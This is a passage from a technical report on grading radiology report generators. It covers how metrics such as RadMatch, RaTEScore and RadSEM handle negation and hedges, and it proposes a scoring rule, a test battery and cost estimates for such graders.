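Some of the unsupported claims could be real findings that the radiologist left out, so the result depends partly on how RadMatch treats findings the radiologist's report doesn't mention. On one abdominal dataset, the best model would match the fixed report if 3% of its unsupported claims did not count as errors. On two other datasets, the share would have to be 43% and 69%. If each unsupported claim counted as half an error, 7 of the 41 combinations would beat the fixed report, up from 2.

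The fixed report misses nearly all abnormalities, so it is useless to a patient who has one. It still scores well because an error count weights missed and invented findings equally. On MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, an empty report averages 2.86 significant errors and the fixed report 2.53, so denials written without seeing the image lower the average by a third of an error. On three of the four CT datasets, they don't lower it at all.

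### How other metrics treat negation

RaTEScore, a 2024 metric, extracts medical terms from both reports and compares their meanings. Its designers intended it to be sensitive to negation, but Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *RadSEM* that it often misses a reversal. They used 599 sentences, each with one rewrite that keeps the meaning and one that reverses it. RaTEScore scored the faithful rewrite higher in 62.4% of cases, compared with 98.0% for GREEN and 99.7% for their own metric, RadSEM.

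RadSEM splits both reports into single findings and gives no credit for matching two statements that can't both be true. It scores abnormal and normal findings separately. Each score is $2M/(2M+U)$, where $M$ is the credit for matched findings and $U$ is the number of unmatched findings in either report. The final score is 0.9 times the abnormal score plus 0.1 times the normal score. In one example, a report wrongly denies two of a patient's abnormalities, a curved spine and a prominent aorta. The abnormal score is $8/10$ and the normal score is $30/32$, for a total of 0.814. Unlike RadMatch, RadSEM penalizes denials that the radiologist didn't make, but only in the normal score, which has a weight of 0.1.

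RadSEM penalizes a lost hedge very little because it treats doubt as a detail, like size or shape. Suppose a report correctly states four abnormal findings but turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia". By RadSEM's formula, the abnormal score falls from 1 to about 0.98, whereas it would have fallen to 0.86 if the report had denied pneumonia.

Yang and colleagues also made five increasingly wrong versions of 2,448 reports. The fourth version turns every abnormal finding into a normal one, and the fifth reverses every statement. RadSEM scored the fifth version below the fourth in 92.6% of cases. BLEU-1, which counts shared words, scored it higher in 65% of cases because the reversed report mentions the original abnormalities again. The test somewhat favours RadSEM because the researchers edited the reports in the same single-finding units that RadSEM scores, and used GPT-5 both to write the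 versions and to run RadSEM.

*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a test for metrics rather than a new metric. Its 400 pairs of reports include dangerous and harmless changes to negation and hedges. Changing "no evidence of pneumothorax" to "pneumothorax is present" is dangerous, while changing "no pleural effusion" to "no definite pleural effusion" is harmless. RaTEScore gave the dangerous negation changes an average of 91.7 out of 100 and the harmless ones 64.6, when the harmless ones should score higher. Of the nine metrics tested, only GREEN and CheXbert F1 scored the harmless changes higher, and GREEN did so by just two points.

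These averages come from ten pairs of each kind. The researchers also kept the surrounding text in the dangerous pairs but cut much of it from the harmless ones, which makes any metric based on similarity look worse. A fairer test would use the same surrounding text for both.

*Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a negative F1 score to measure how well the conditions denied in a system's report match those denied in the radiologist's. The score penalises both missing and extra denials. The best system tested scored only 0.077. Among conditions with enough test cases, it scored 0.156 on the five that radiologists deny most often.

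The same study shows why a grader should take the doctor's question into account. When a report did not describe a pneumothorax as present or possible, the radiologist explicitly denied it 42.7% of the time if the doctor had mentioned it and 9.1% of the time if the doctor had not. For fractures, the figures were 14.0% and 0.3%. The difference was significant for every condition except an enlarged heart.

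### A specification for other subjects

The evidence so far suggests a grader with five steps. Researchers have tested parts of the first four, mostly in medicine, and the fifth is a proposal.

1. **Record polarity, certainty and scope with each claim.** Scope here includes the person, place and period that the claim covers. The grader also keeps the original sentence, so that a program can flag any claim whose assertion status has changed during extraction. RadMatch's audit supports such records in radiology, but the flagging step is untested.
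2. **Send absence claims to a coverage check.** Each piece of evidence carries a statement of what it describes completely, and the grader applies the coverage rule to that statement. Tests of the rule on question answering support stating coverage explicitly. None of the graders described here includes such a check.
3. **Check required facts from a list.** A model draws up the list from the question and the evidence before it reads the answer, then runs a presence check on each item. Fox and colleagues tested this on clinical notes, where it found more omissions than an open question but still missed most of them.
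4. **Score positive and negative claims separately.** RadSEM and the negative F1 do this for radiology reports, but neither study trained a model on the result.
5. **Give no credit for negatives nobody asked about.** False ones should still lose credit. Nguyen and colleagues' figures on what radiologists deny support the idea, and RadRef's weights come close to it.

The list in the third step should not require more than a good writer would provide. Even when the doctor had asked about pneumothorax, more than half of the reports without a pneumothorax did not deny it by name. A broader statement such as "no acute cardiopulmonary process" may already answer the doctor's question, so the presence check should accept it when it clearly covers the item.

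One possible scoring rule, again a proposal, is to calculate for each polarity

$$\frac{s-w}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of required items (or 1 if there are none), $s$ is the number of them that the text states with the verifier's support, and $w$ is the number of claims that the evidence contradicts or leaves open. If the verifier supports a claim with probability $q$, stating a required item changes the numerator by $q-(1-q)=2q-1$ on average, so it pays when $q$ is above one half. An optional negative changes it by $-(1-q)$, which is never positive. Padding therefore cannot raise the score, and the break-even point no longer shifts with the quality of the rest of the text. "The record doesn't say" costs nothing, while an unfounded denial does.

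The rule also gives no credit for useful positive claims that aren't on the list. A developer who wants detailed answers could give a small, capped bonus for such claims when they are supported.

The simplest way to grade an uncertain claim is to count it as unsupported if it is more certain than the evidence. The grader needs some tolerance for small changes in wording. Clinicians working with Li and colleagues judged a change from "possible" to "likely" harmless in one case, but RadMatch does not allow adding a hedge to a critical finding.

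### A test battery

A grader can pass one kind of test and fail another, so the results for each kind need to be reported separately. The proposed battery below combines tests from several studies.

| Test | What changes | The grader passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity-flipped pairs | One "not", with the evidence unchanged | It accepts the true version and rejects the false one |
| Hedge changes | A justified hedge disappears, an unjustified one appears, or only the wording changes | It penalises the first two changes and ignores the third |
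| Same evidence, different coverage | Only the statement of what the source covers | It changes its verdict on the absence claim |
| Deleted facts | One required fact disappears from the whole text | It flags the gap and leaves the intact text alone |
| Added true negatives | Five or ten correct denials that nobody asked for | The score does not rise |
| Fixed all-negative answer | The same denials in answer to every question | It earns nothing overall on a balanced set |

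The polarity test needs equal numbers of true and false denials, so that a grader can't score well on it by rejecting every denial. For the last test, the finding should be present in half of the cases. Under the proposed rule, a system that always denies the finding then gains a point whenever the finding is absent and loses one whenever it is present. On ordinary cases, where most denials are true, that system would earn credit without using the evidence.

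A pass rule has to allow for chance. If a grader is right on a share $a$ of $N$ independent items, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}.$$

For a measured accuracy of 90% on 200 items, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4.2 percentage points either way. Each negation group in ReEvalMed has ten pairs, and a grader that gets nine of them right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 98%. A reasonable rule is to test 200 items of each kind and require the lower end of the interval to be at least 85% for each, which a measured 90% would just meet. For false alarms, the upper end should be no more than 10%, which allows a measured rate of up to 6% on 200 items.

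Items from the same document are not independent, so the battery should draw on many documents. The 85% limit is a judgement and may be too low for some uses. Omission detection would not currently meet that limit.

### The example report

The short report from the beginning reads "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Cannot exclude pneumonia." Suppose the doctor ordered the X-ray to check for a pneumothorax after removing a chest tube. The radiologist's report agrees with all three statements and adds that the heart is enlarged.

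RadMatch would rank "no pneumothorax" as critical because it answers the doctor's question. It would count one significant error, the omission of the enlarged heart. If the report had said "no definite pneumothorax", RadMatch would count a second. If the doctor had asked no question, leaving out "no pneumothorax" would not count as an error.

Factual precision is 3/3 despite the omission. Under the proposed rule, the list has three positive or uncertain items (the effusion, the possible pneumonia and the enlarged heart) and one negative item. The report scores $2/3$ on the first group and $1/1$ on the second.

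Adding ten supported denials that nobody asked for would leave both scores unchanged but raise $S/(1+T)$ from 0.75 to 0.93. Adding "no rib fracture" when the evidence doesn't cover the ribs would lower the negative score from 1 to 0. Changing "cannot exclude pneumonia" to "pneumonia" would lower the positive score from $2/3$ to 0, because the report would lose a correct item and gain an unsupported claim. A developer who finds this too harsh could give $w$ a smaller weight.

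### Model calls and false alarms

RadMatch makes three or four model calls to grade a pair of chest X-ray reports. With Gemma 4 31B, an open model, on two consumer graphics cards, this takes 7 to 13 seconds, and a pair of CT reports takes 50 seconds. Running 32 pairs at once cuts the average to about 0.6 seconds per pair for ReXVal's short X-ray reports and 4 seconds for CT reports. At those speeds, grading 16 sampled answers to each of 1,000 training prompts would take about 2.6 hours for the X-ray reports and 18 hours for CT.

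The proposed grader would need a similar number of calls, plus at least one more when an answer contains absence claims. It can prepare the list of required facts once per prompt and reuse it for every sampled answer. In Fox and colleagues' tests, checking each fact separately cost about nine times as much as a single call.

False alarms also add up across checks. If each of 20 independent checks has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of faultless texts will get at least one. A shorter list of required facts lowers that rate but leaves more omissions unchecked. Error counts also depend on the judge. On the same ReXVal reports, Gemma 4 31B found an average of 1.46 errors per report and GPT-4.1 found 1.62, although the two agreed equally well with radiologists. A developer who changes the judge therefore has to rerun the battery and reset any thresholds.
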